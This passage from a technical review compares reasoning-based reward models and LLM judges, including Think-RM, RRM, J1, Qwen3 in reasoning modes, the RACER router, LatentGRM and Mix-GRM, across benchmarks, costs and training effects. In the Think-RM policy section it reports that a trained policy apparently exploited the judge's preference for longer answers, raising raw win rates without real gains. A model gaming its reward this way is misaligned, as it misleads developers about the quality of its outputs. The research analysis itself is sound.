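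Think-RM's gains varied by category. On RewardBench, it beat the judge trained on human reasons, which used sixteen votes, by 12.3 points on Chat Hard, 5.9 on Reasoning and 1.4 on Chat, but trailed it by 1.1 on Safety. On RM-Bench, it beat the judge trained on QwQ's explanations, also with sixteen votes, by 11.8 points on mathematics, 6.7 on chat, 2.7 on safety and 1.4 on code.

These results only partly fit the idea that long reasoning helps where answers are checkable. Code is checkable, yet Think-RM scored 54.7% on it, barely above chance. An 8-billion-parameter model may be unable to find subtle bugs, however much it writes. The gain on chat is larger than one would expect from this idea, although RM-Bench has few chat prompts. The average is weighted toward mathematics, which makes up about 40% of the items. If the four categories counted equally, the lead over voting would shrink from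 6.5 points to 5.7.

On HelpSteer3, Think-RM scored 80.3% on code, compared with 72.9% for a scalar model trained on the same pairs. Both scored 70.7% on general prompts, and the scalar model was slightly ahead on multilingual prompts and 1.7 points ahead on science and technology. Long traces account for little of Think-RM's lead on code, since a single short judgement in the style of QwQ's explanations scored 78.7%. On HelpSteer2, the judge trained on human reasons scored 81.0% with about 100 tokens, and Think-RM scored half a point higher with ten times as many.

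Hong and colleagues also trained judges to grade how much better one answer is than the other, on a six-point scale. A judge that picked the better answer but misjudged the margin earned half the reward. With this training, the long-trace judge scored about four points higher than voting on RewardBench but 0.6 points lower on HelpSteer3.

### Training a policy with Think-RM

Better verdicts should produce better policies when developers use the judge as a source of reward. Hong and colleagues tested this by training the same Llama model on 3,000 prompts. Think-RM compares answers without scoring them individually, so they had the policy write four answers to each prompt and let the judge compare them in pairs. For answers *i* and *j*, each comparison contributes

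$$d_{ij} = \pm\frac{1}{|R|}$$

where |*R*| is the length of the reasoning trace, and the sign is positive if the judge prefers *i*. An answer's advantage grows with the sum of its results against the other three. A verdict after 500 tokens counts four times as much as one after 2,000, because the researchers treat a long trace as a sign that the two answers are close.

AlpacaEval 2.0 then used GPT-4 to judge the trained policies against a reference model. Because GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, the benchmark also reports a length-corrected win rate.

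| Source of the reward | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.1 | 24.5 | 2,296 |
| Scalar model | 33.1 | 27.5 | 2,300 |
| Human reasons, 4 votes | 40.3 | 31.9 | 2,430 |
| QwQ's explanations, 4 votes | 41.1 | 31.7 | 2,408 |
| Think-RM | 47.2 | 31.6 | 2,838 |

Think-RM gave the highest raw win rate by six points, but its advantage over short judgements disappeared after controlling for length. The policy trained with it wrote answers about 17% longer than those of the other policies trained with generative judges. It may have learned to exploit a preference for length in the judge, even though the prompt names verbosity as a criterion.

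Hong and colleagues suggest that the training prompts were too easy for long reasoning to matter. On test pairs from the same source, Think-RM was right 65.0% of the time and a short judge 64.4%, so the two gave rewards of similar quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, later found that judges with longer thinking led to better policies in a different set-up.

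### Reward Reasoning Model: no example judgements

RRM learned to judge without examples of reasoning about judging, but its starting models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long reasoning traces. RM-R1 included judges built from the same models, but RRM used several times as many training pairs. About 180,000 of RRM's pairs contained a correct and an incorrect answer to a question with a known solution. The rest came from existing preference data or had labels from GPT-4o.

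For comparison, the researchers trained DirectJudge, which used the same data and starting models but gave its verdict without reasoning. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Category | DirectJudge-7B | RRM-7B | DirectJudge-32B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Chat Hard | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
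| Overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

Only the Reasoning category improved clearly at both sizes. For the larger judge, reasoning eliminated about four fifths of the errors in that category. The smaller judge gained 10.5 points there, even though its training mix left out the 180,000 pairs with known solutions. In the other categories, some scores rose and others fell. The smaller judge lost 4.8 points on Safety, which is about two and a half standard errors and so unlikely to be chance, but the larger judge had no such loss.

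This result differs most from Think-RM's on Chat Hard, where Think-RM gained 12 points over short judgements but RRM-32B scored four points below a judge that wrote no reasoning. The amount of training data may explain the difference. A judge trained on 6,000 pairs has to reason through why an attractive answer is wrong, while one trained on 420,000 may learn to recognise such answers directly.

Some evidence suggests that thinking before a verdict helps on more subjective tasks. On PandaLM Test, where people labelled answers for qualities such as clarity and formality, RRM's rate of agreement with the labels was 2.6 points higher than DirectJudge's at the smaller model size and 2.1 points higher at the larger one.

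*Reward Reasoning Model* tested two ways of using more computation after training. The first was voting. On RewardBench, sixteen votes raised RRM-7B's score from 82.2% to 84.8%, but RRM-32B's only from 91.2% to 91.9%. On PPE pairs testing knowledge, mathematics and science, five votes raised RRM-32B's score from 80.7% to 81.7%.

The second was to limit the length of the trace. When a trace reached the limit, the researchers cut it off and gave the judge up to 100 more tokens to state its verdict. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the limit for judges of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This test is cleaner than RM-R1's, because a judge that ran out of thinking tokens could still answer. But a trace cut off partway is a poor substitute for one the judge planned to be short, so the result may exaggerate how much length a judge needs.

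The two experiments did not hold compute equal, so they do not show whether extra tokens help more as longer reasoning or as more votes. Extra judgements did bring quickly diminishing returns. In one test, RRM-32B had to pick the best of eight answers to each MATH problem. A knockout tournament takes seven comparisons and chose a correct answer for 90.0% of problems. Comparing every pair of answers takes 28 comparisons and gave 90.3%. Repeating each match of the tournament eight times takes 56 and gave 90.4%. For 8.3% of the problems, none of the eight answers was right, so even a perfect judge would have scored 91.7%.

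### J1: making the labels by construction

Preference labels for open-ended requests are usually matters of opinion. J1 avoids this by deliberately generating a worse answer. Its training data has 17,000 pairs of answers to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 5,000 pairs for MATH problems.

In one WildChat prompt, a user describes a bag, a table and a box in a row and asks whether the arrangement is possible. The user puts the table between the bag on the left and the box on the right, but also says that the bag is further right than the box, so the arrangement is impossible. A language model wrote a similar puzzle in which the order bag, box, table satisfies every statement, and correctly answered "possible". J1's training pairs this answer with the original puzzle, where it is wrong. The judge has to decide which answer fits the original puzzle,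 and a program can check its verdict against the known label.

The same method works for a letter of condolence. A model might change the recipient in the request from a close friend to a colleague, then write a good letter for the colleague. The label marking that letter as the worse response to the original request is fairly likely to be correct, but the judge only learns to notice when a letter answers the wrong request. It isn't trained to choose the more tactful of two letters to the right person.

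RewardBench's Chat Hard category also contains answers to slightly altered instructions, so J1's training data resembles part of the test. This may help explain why the best J1 judge, built on Qwen3-32B, scored 89.5% on Chat Hard, more than six points above RM-R1.

Frick and colleagues' PPE is a better test of whether the training improves judgements of taste, because its preference part uses human votes. Whitehouse and colleagues report an overall PPE score and a separate score for correctness. If the overall score is the average of the two parts, the preference score can be calculated from these two scores.

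| Judge | Correctness before | Correctness after | Preference before | Preference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-8B | 54.7 | 59.2 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 65.7 | 72.9 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| J1-Qwen-32B (multitask) | 66.5 | 76.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The two larger judges gained 7 and 10 points on correctness and almost nothing on preference. Reasoning about a verdict may help only where there is a right answer, but there are other possible causes. Human votes are inconsistent, which limits how accurately any judge can predict them, and J1's training contained no pairs that differed only in taste. The smallest judge did improve on preference, perhaps because it started close to chance.

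### Position bias and pointwise judges

Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its verdict on 44% of PPE's correctness pairs when the two answers swapped places. A judge guessing at random would change it on 50%. Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of every pair in the same training batch, and in one version they gave the reward only if the judge was right in both orders.

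With this consistency reward, a judge also gains less from guessing. A judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time but never receives the consistency reward. One that guesses separately for each order of the answers receives it a quarter of the time.

| Training | Correct in one order | Correct in both orders | Verdict changes with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
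| Pairs in one random order | 58.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Pairs in both orders | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Both orders with consistency reward | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Training on both orders of each response pair made little difference on PPE until the reward depended on consistent verdicts across the two orders. Even then, the verdict changed with the order on more than a quarter of pairs, and accuracy in a single order did not improve.

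A pointwise judge avoids the problem by reading one answer at a time. J1's pointwise version scores each answer from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. Training it doesn't require labeled scores, because the judge is rewarded when it gives the better answer of a pair the higher score. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a multitask judge on both formats, and it was more accurate in each than judges trained on only one.

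Pointwise judges have a different weakness. They often give both answers the same score. The 70-billion-parameter version was right on 65.0% of the correctness pairs and tied on 13.7%. The pairwise version was right on 72.9% in one order but on only 61.2% in both orders. Breaking the pointwise judge's ties at random would raise its accuracy to about 71.9%, so ties account for most of the gap between it and the pairwise judge's single-order result.

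Ties also explain much of the pointwise judge's large gain from repeated sampling. Averaging 32 scores raised its accuracy from 65.0% to 74.8%, while a majority vote of 32 raised the pairwise judge's only from 72.9% to 73.7%. Random tie-breaking alone would have given the pointwise judge about seven of its roughly ten points. The remaining three suggest that averaged scores also capture small differences that a single score misses.

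### Shorter judgements against long reasoning learned elsewhere

Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1 with Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Those models write long traces but were not trained specifically as judges. Across five benchmarks, J1 averaged 61.9% against their 54.7% at 8 billion parameters, and 75.0% against 67.4% at 70 billion. Training on 22,000 judging tasks therefore helped more than training on a large amount of long reasoning about other tasks. J1's reasoning still appears to help, since a scalar model trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama on the same pairs scored 2.3 points lower on PPE and 3.1 lower on RewardBench.

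Whitehouse and colleagues also report higher scores for DeepSeek-R1 as a judge than Liu, Wang and colleagues did. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' test on 300 RewardBench items, it scored 73.3% on Safety and 84.9% overall. Whitehouse and colleagues list it at 86.4% on Safety and 90.6% overall, ahead of DeepSeek-GRM's overall score of 86.0%. The difference on Safety is about two and a half times the standard error of the smaller test, so the prompt or model version probably contributed along with sampling error. With the higher score, DeepSeek-R1 trails DeepSeek-GRM on Safety by less than two points instead of almost 15, so long reasoning no longer appears to be a large disadvantage there. DeepSeek-R1 is still ahead on Reasoning, at 97.4% against 83.8%.

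### What reinforcement learning did to the length of traces

Think-RM's traces became shorter under reinforcement learning. J1's traces levelled off at around 500 tokens for most pairwise versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge, and at 300 to 400 for the pointwise version, which has only one answer to discuss. These lengths are far below the 4,096-token limit and well short of long reasoning. RM-R1's judgements also changed little in length.

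*Reward Reasoning Model* does not report trace lengths during training, but it compares the wording of RRM-32B's judgements with those of its starting model. The share of judgements containing a reflective expression such as "wait" or "verify" rose from 53% to 63%, and the share with a change of approach rose from 34% to 41%. The share that explicitly broke the problem into parts fell from 17% to 8%. This indicates that the judge reasons differently after training, although longer traces would also contain more of these expressions.

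In one J1 experiment, Whitehouse and colleagues added an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for less predictable output to encourage exploration. The judgements became longer and more repetitive, and average accuracy over the five benchmarks fell from 61.8% to 59.3%.

None of the three papers reports traces growing as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, from hundreds of tokens to many thousands. Trace length seems to depend more on the starting point than on the reward. Think-RM's traces started out longer than necessary and became shorter, while J1's Llama judges started from an ordinary instruction-following model and settled on short traces. Both outcomes make sense if further text soon stops changing a judge's verdict. J1's judges may also have settled on traces that were too short. GRPO can reinforce long traces only if the model sometimes writes them, and Think-RM's warm-up showed that an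 8-billion-parameter Llama model can benefit from traces several times as long as J1's.

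## The same judge with reasoning switched on and off

RM-R1, Think-RM, RRM and J1 differ in size, starting model and training data, so their scores do not show how much of a judge's accuracy comes from reasoning. A hybrid model allows a cleaner test, because it can judge the same pairs of answers with the same parameters, either after writing a long reasoning trace or directly.

The comparison is still imperfect. Developers train the two modes on different examples, so a poor score with reasoning off may partly reflect weaker training for that mode. Reasoning also takes several times as many tokens, which a developer could instead use for a vote among short judgements, as Hong and colleagues did. The hybrid models in these tests were not specially trained as judges, so the results show how reasoning learned on other tasks affects judging.

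### Qwen3 in two modes

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions in mathematics, code, logic and college-level knowledge. The instructions were almost identical, but they asked the judge for "a short explanation" with reasoning off and "an explanation" with it on, so the experiment compares writing a little text with writing a lot.

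The table shows average accuracy on the data the researchers used to test their method for choosing between the modes. The last column gives the ratio of tokens used with reasoning to tokens used without it. These ratios come from a run in which the models reasoned on more than 99% of pairs.

| Parameters | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Token multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 70.0 | 78.4 | 19.1 |
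| 4 billion | 82.0 | 86.5 | 6.3 |
| 8 billion | 82.2 | 87.9 | 6.4 |

Reasoning eliminated between a quarter and a third of the errors at each model size. The two larger models gained about five points by writing six times as much text. That is a larger gain relative to the extra text than DeepSeek-GRM got from voting, although the benchmarks differ.

Reasoning produced the largest gains in mathematics and code, where it also took the least extra computation. On safety and knowledge questions the gains were small, and in some cases reasoning lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that skills learned from solving problems transfer effectively to judging, even when the model hasn't been trained as a judge. Their results by subject support a narrower claim, that the skills transfer when the judge has to work something out. The averages also depend on the mix of subjects.

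The increase in token use from reasoning also varied with the material. Switching reasoning on multiplied the 4-billion-parameter model's token use by 3.4 on a set of safety pairs and by 11.2 on Magpie Ultra, a broad collection of synthetic requests.

### Where reasoning helped, changed nothing or hurt

One JudgeBench problem required counting the factors of 7 in the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the count is 8. Answer B missed the extra factor. The judge chose B with reasoning off because B's explanation was more detailed. With reasoning on, it did the calculation, found the mistake and chose A.

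One question asked why Mars looks red, and one answer named iron oxide while the other named copper oxide. The judge recognised the error with reasoning on or off, so the reasoning trace only added computation.

In the example where reasoning hurt, the judge compared two answers to a multiple-choice question about a medical examination. Answer A gave an option about testing vibration sense with a 128 Hz tuning fork, and answer B, which the label favours, gave a different option. The reasoning judge decided that the question was mainly about vibration, criticised B for not explaining why 128 Hz is better than 256 Hz, and preferred A.

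Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations. But the judge's medical assessment was no better with reasoning off. It treated three of the options as correct and chose B because it was more detailed and settled on a single answer. The judge may have lacked the relevant fact in both modes and reached the right verdict by luck with reasoning off.

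### Deciding when to reason

To save tokens, Zhang and colleagues tried asking three models whether each pair required reasoning, but all three answered yes on at least 99.5% of pairs. They therefore trained a separate router, a small neural network called RACER, which takes a numerical representation of the question and both answers and chooses whether to turn reasoning on. Its training data covered 40,000 pairs and recorded whether each mode reached the right verdict and how many tokens it used.

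The router maximises accuracy while keeping the average cost within a budget. For a pair *z*, let Δ*p* be the increase in the chance of a correct verdict from reasoning, and Δ*c* the extra cost, in multiples of a judgement without reasoning. Leaving aside an adjustment described below, the best probability of reasoning is

$$\pi(\text{on} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta p - \lambda \Delta c)/\beta}}$$

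Here λ is the penalty per unit of computation and rises as the budget tightens, while β controls how random the choice is. As an invented example, suppose λ is 0.02. If reasoning raises the chance of a correct verdict on the factors of 7 from 60% to 90% and takes 10 extra units of computation, the gain of 0.30 exceeds the penalty of 0.20, so the router turns reasoning on. If it raises the chance on the Mars question from 98% to 99% and takes 4 extra units, the gain of 0.01 is less than the penalty of 0.08, so the router leaves reasoning off. With β at 0.005, the value used in the experiments, both choices are almost certain.

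The pairs a judge evaluates in use may differ from those in training, so RACER gives more weight in training to pairs it currently gets wrong. It can do the same for pairs that take unusually large amounts of compute to judge. In the benchmark tests, a wrong verdict counted about 2.7 times as much as a right one, and the researchers turned off the adjustment for compute.

The router was also tested on two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, an ordinary one and one that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Always using the ordinary model gave 67.3% accuracy, and always using the reasoning model gave 79.9% at 4.1 times the cost. The router reached 80.4% at 2.5 times the cost, while choosing between the models at random reached 75.0% at 2.9 times. A router can beat constant reasoning by turning reasoning off for some of the pairs where it leads to a wrong verdict. Since reasoning helps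 mostly in mathematics and code, comparing the router with a simple rule that turns reasoning on for those subjects would show how much else the router has learned.

### Judging by one criterion at a time

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 425 prompts that include an image. People had labelled which of two answers was better on each of several criteria, such as factual accuracy, clarity or efficiency, and the judge had to apply one criterion at a time. Some prompts were open-ended, and others posed problems in subjects such as mathematics and science. For the problems, the researchers kept only pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, so a judge could not pick the better answer just by solving the problem.

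The table shows accuracy across all criteria.

| Model | Open-ended, off | Open-ended, on | Problems, off | Problems, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4 | 65.1 | 71.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 60.6 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5 | 64.9 | 71.4 | 73.9 |

Reasoning helped both 8-billion-parameter judges, but the larger ones gained little or lost slightly. Only the InternVL models let users switch reasoning on and off. Qwen3-VL comes as two separately trained models, so its large gain at 8 billion parameters may partly reflect the extra training. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL model's gains are less than twice the standard error of a single score, which is about 1.5 points for the open-ended prompts and 2.3 for the problems.

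The results on conflicting criteria are more informative. When one answer is more accurate and the other is clearer, a judge that guesses gets both verdicts right a quarter of the time. On open-ended prompts, InternVL3.5-8B got both right 25.0% of the time without reasoning and 32.3% with it. On the problems, its rate rose from 28.8% to 39.2% with reasoning. Reasoning seems to have helped the small model apply the criterion it was given instead of repeating an overall preference. The 38-billion-parameter version did not show this gain, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models can already follow criteria without thinking at length.

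### Legal answers

Legal work involves both checkable facts and professional judgement. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks in Chinese, from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. The judge models were given each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3 | 83.0 |
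| Qwen3-14B | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.1 | 74.9 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that thinking usually improves performance, though any benefit from reasoning here is very small. Four of the five judges improved, but five coin tosses give at least four heads 19% of the time, and each score has a standard error of about one point.

Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score by 5.7 points in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues but lowered it by 0.9 points on legal answers. Qwen3-4B gained 4.5 points in Zhang's experiment and 1.7 on legal answers. The prompts differed, but the same models benefited by such different amounts that the value of reasoning seems to depend heavily on what is being judged.

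A reference answer helped much more than reasoning did. With reasoning on, it raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 86.9% to 91.8% and Qwen3-14B from 77.8% to 86.1%. Reference answers had also helped DeepSeek-GRM. A judge can often work out a mathematical answer by reasoning, but it cannot derive the wording of a statute it does not remember, which may be why reasoning adds so little in law.

### How well general models judge

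General-purpose models have become strong judges without special training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, a paper from a different group, report these scores:

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 92.1 | 91.4 | 83.9 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.3 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 |

In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.9% on a sample of RewardBench and 90.6% in a later test. Both newer models can run with or without reasoning, so their scores alone do not show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning. Their RewardBench scores are close to the maximum, but PPE, which includes votes by human users, remains much harder.

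*Beyond Length Scaling* reports RewardBench 2 accuracy on pairs of answers, so its scores look higher than those in the benchmark's usual format, in which a judge must pick the best of four answers. A judge that was right 92.1% of the time on each of the three pairs containing the best answer would pick the best of four 78% of the time, if its errors were independent.

High scores on general benchmarks do not guarantee good judgement in a specialised field. On the legal pairs, with reasoning on, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 77.8% and the older DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.3%. Huang and colleagues found that the best general models beat all the trained reward models they tested, including 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 and RRM, which scored 68.2% and 69.2%. But those general models are much larger than the reward models. At 8 billion parameters, a scalar model from the Skywork series built on Qwen3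 scored 78.1%, higher than Qwen3-8B with reasoning on or off.

### What a judge adds to the cost of training

The compute needed for judging matters most in reinforcement learning, where the policy produces millions of outputs. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, timed Rubric-RM, an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes about 660 tokens per judgement on chat questions. It took 540 seconds on eight chips to judge 716 comparisons five times each, or about 6 chip-seconds for all five judgements of a comparison.

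The training run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero gives a sense of scale. Each step, with 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, took about 35,000 chip-seconds. If Rubric-RM had supplied the rewards by comparing every pair of outputs to the same question, each step would have needed

$$32 \times \frac{16 \times 15}{2} = 3840$$

comparisons. At 6 chip-seconds each, they would add about 23,000 chip-seconds, or two thirds of the original cost. Comparing each output only with one fixed answer would take 512 comparisons and add about 9%. The estimate ignores differences between chips. A larger judge, or one that writes thousands of tokens, would cost several times as much.

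### Compressing written judgements

Yuan and colleagues tried to reduce this cost with LatentGRM, a judge that replaces most of its text with vectors. A language model represents each token *v* as a list of numbers, its embedding *E*(*v*). At each step, LatentGRM blends the embeddings of the ten most likely tokens into one vector:

$$z_i = \sum_{v} \alpha_{i,v}\,E(v)$$

The weights α add up to 1. The vector becomes the input for the next step, and only the final verdict appears as text.

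The training data are 35,612 written judgements, each based on a rubric. An encoder compresses each judgement into vectors, reducing the average judgement from 773 tokens to 97 vectors. A decoder learns to recover the rest of the judgement and the verdict from these vectors. The judge then learns to generate such vectors itself and to state a verdict.

With five votes, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 69.0% on eight sets of mostly open-ended and instruction-following tasks, compared with 68.1% for Rubric-RM, which had the same training data and base model. It ran six to seven times as fast as Rubric-RM on the four sets where the researchers timed both judges. At its speed on chat questions, comparing every pair in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero example would add about 11% to the compute time of a step. Both judges received rubrics that another model had written in advance, and the timings exclude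 the time spent writing them.

To check whether the vectors carry information about the criteria, Yuan and colleagues changed one criterion in a rubric, for example from brevity to thoroughness, generated new vectors, and gave them to the judge with the original rubric. On average, this multiplied the odds of the judge choosing the answer favoured by the changed criterion by about 16, so the vectors do affect the verdict. A developer cannot read the vectors directly, but a separate model translated them into text and recovered every criterion's assessment in 94% of test judgements. That test used vectors compressed from written judgements, so it does not establish how faithfully the translation explains verdicts that LatentGRM reaches by itself.

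It is also unclear how much intermediate work these tasks require, if any. Yuan and colleagues trained another judge, DirectJudge, to output only the verdict. The table shows average accuracy over four sets from RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

| Judge | One vote | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge | 69.8 | 71.8 |
| Rubric-RM | 67.4 | 72.1 |
| LatentGRM | 70.4 | 73.5 |

With one vote, the judge that wrote no reasoning scored higher than the one that wrote about 660 tokens, and only 0.6 points lower than LatentGRM. LatentGRM's lead was clearest on Chat Hard, where it beat DirectJudge by 5.6 points with five votes. The evaluation had no separate sets for mathematics or safety, and included code only as part of a mixed set. It remains untested whether the vectors can preserve a calculation like the one about factors of 7, where missing a single step changes the verdict.

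## Mix-GRM: many principles or one deep check

Most experiments on reasoning judges vary how much the judge writes. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (March 2026), Zhang and colleagues argue that the kind of reasoning matters more than its length. They distinguish breadth, where the judge compares the answers on many principles, from depth, where it solves the task first and then checks the answers against its solution. Their 8-billion-parameter judge, Mix-GRM, learned to use breadth for questions of preference and depth for questions with right or wrong answers. RM-R1 had made a similar distinction by prompting the judge to classify each item, but Zhang and colleagues also trained judges on each form alone, so they could measure the effect of using a form that doesn't suit the task.

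### Building a broad and a deep judgement

Both forms start from ordinary judgements by DeepSeek-V3. The model then splits each judgement into units, each containing a principle, a comparison of the two answers on that principle, and a preference for one of them.

To make a broad judgement, the model merges the units from at least two sampled judgements of the same answers. It combines principles that mean the same thing and keeps the rest, even if they appear in only one judgement. For a deep judgement, the model first works through the user's request itself. It then picks the one to three most important principles and compares the answers again using its own solution, ignoring the earlier comparisons. In both cases the principles come from the judge's own reading of the item, whereas in some other systems a separate model writes a rubric in advance.

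In one of the paper's examples, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is really a puppet of Pakistan. Answer A gives a detailed account in English. Answer B replies in Japanese that "puppet" is too simple a description, and is labelled the better answer. The broad judgement applied principles about nuance, cultural sensitivity and answering in the user's language, and chose B. The deep judgement analysed the history, used thorough context as its main principle, and chose A. The extra historical analysis did not help, because history was not the main difference between the answers.

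In an invented mathematics example, the task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 5. Answer A gives 60 in one line. Answer B shows its working, adding the 50 numbers divisible by 2 to the 20 divisible by 5 to get 70. A broad judgement might list clarity, visible working and completeness, all of which favour B. Merging several sampled judgements would reveal the mistake only if at least one of them had identified it. A deep judgement starts by solving the problem. Ten of the numbers are divisible by both 2 and 5, so B counts them twice. The correct answer is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60, so the deep judgement favours A.

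The paper's chemistry example had the same result. The broad judgement favoured an answer that discussed all eight options but wrongly stated that magnesium displaces potassium. The deep judgement derived the correct reaction and rejected that answer.

### One form against the other

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned judges on about 9,000 judgements in each style. The table shows average accuracy on preference tasks, such as chat and helpfulness, and on correctness tasks, such as mathematics, code and factual questions.

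| Training judgements | Preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 68.2 | 72.2 |
| Breadth only | 69.3 | 70.2 |
| Depth only | 65.9 | 72.8 |
| Breadth for preference, depth for correctness | 70.0 | 73.5 |

Breadth raised accuracy on preference tasks by 1.1 points and lowered it on correctness tasks by 2.0. Depth lowered accuracy on preference tasks by 2.3 points and raised it on correctness tasks by 0.6. On both kinds of task, the wrong form lowered accuracy more than the right form raised it. The mixture gained 1.8 points on preference tasks and 1.3 on correctness tasks, slightly more than the better specialised judge gained on each.

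Length does not explain these differences. Broad judgements averaged 824 tokens in testing and deep ones 702, yet the broad judge was less accurate on correctness tasks. However, the experiment compares forms at similar lengths, all under a thousand tokens, and does not test what a much longer judgement would add. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge built on a long-reasoning model scored 89.4% on PPE's mathematics pairs, ahead of the fully trained Mix-GRM's 86.7%, but was far behind on preference tasks.

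Breadth may also be less harmful on correctness tasks than it appears from the table. When the researchers merged four judgements instead of two and kept only the ten most frequent principles, the judge scored 71.8 and 72.7 on the two kinds of task. Its average is half a point above the mixture's, though the mixture's broad judgements drew on fewer samples. Some of the harm probably came from rare, poor principles that merging had added.

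### The unequal gain from reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues then trained the judges for 100 steps with a reward for the correct verdict. They sampled eight judgements of each pair and used a weak KL penalty of 0.001.

| Judge | Preference before | Preference after | Correctness before | Correctness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.2 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 78.7 |

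The baseline judge gained 0.7 points on preference and 4.2 on correctness. Both gains are from the same judge and training run, so differences in model size or starting point cannot explain the gap. The mixed judge gained 2.6 points on preference, half its 5.2-point gain on correctness.

Reinforcement learning improved the baseline only slightly on average across preference tasks, because large gains on some test sets were mostly cancelled out by losses on others. Its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.7% on a RewardBench 2 set that tests whether answers stay on topic, but fell from 80.5% to 73.8% on RMB's helpfulness pairs.

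The division between preference and correctness is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues count two sets about following precise instructions as preference, although a program can check many such instructions, and Frick and colleagues had put one of these sets in PPE's correctness part. The human votes in PPE are a purer measure of preference. After reinforcement learning, the baseline, broad, deep and mixed judges all scored between 65.8% and 66.0% on them, so whatever the mixed judge learned about preference gave it no clear advantage in predicting these votes.

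Zhang and colleagues also report scores on 18 test sets for the judges trained on a single form. The averages in the next table weight these sets equally within each group, so they are somewhat lower than those above.

| Judge | Preference before | Preference after | Correctness before | Correctness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.2 | 66.3 | 68.5 | 72.9 |
| Breadth only | 66.4 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 68.2 |
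| Depth only | 62.6 | 67.8 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Mixed | 66.4 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 75.4 |

Before reinforcement learning, the deep judge trailed the broad one by almost four points on preference tasks. A little reinforcement learning closed that gap and widened the deep judge's lead on correctness tasks from 3.4 points to 6.5. The evidence that depth helps on correctness tasks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that breadth helps on preference tasks.

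The mixed judge still beat both on preference by 2.1 points. More than half of that lead comes from one RewardBench 2 set of 160 prompts about precise instructions. The mixed judge scored 37.5% on this set, the broad judge 28.8% and the deep judge 26.3%. With so few prompts, each score has a standard error of almost four points.

### Whether the judge chose the form by itself

The warm-up data for the mixed judge paired every preference item with a broad judgement and every correctness item with a deep one. After fine-tuning on this data, the judge used the matching form on 73% of test items. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded only verdicts, it did so on 95%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model "spontaneously allocates its reasoning style to match task demands".

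The rise to 95% is a real effect of the reward, but the judge did not have to discover which form suited which task. The warm-up had already taught it the right pairing, imperfectly, and reinforcement learning made the more common choice more common still. This could happen for two reasons. One is that the matching form leads to correct verdicts more often, so GRPO reinforces it. The supervised results suggest that this signal was weak. On preference tasks, the broad judge was right 3.4 points more often than the deep one. If the same gap existed within the mixed judge, a broad judgement's average advantage would exceed a deep one's by only

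$$\frac{0.034}{\sqrt{0.68 \times 0.32}} \approx 0.07$$

The other reason is that reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's outputs to a form it already favours, even when that form is no better. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematical solutions in several formats, some in code and some in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning on grade-school problems then quickly drove each model towards a single format. This was usually the most accurate format, but one model settled on a format that had been less accurate at the start, and its overall accuracy fell.

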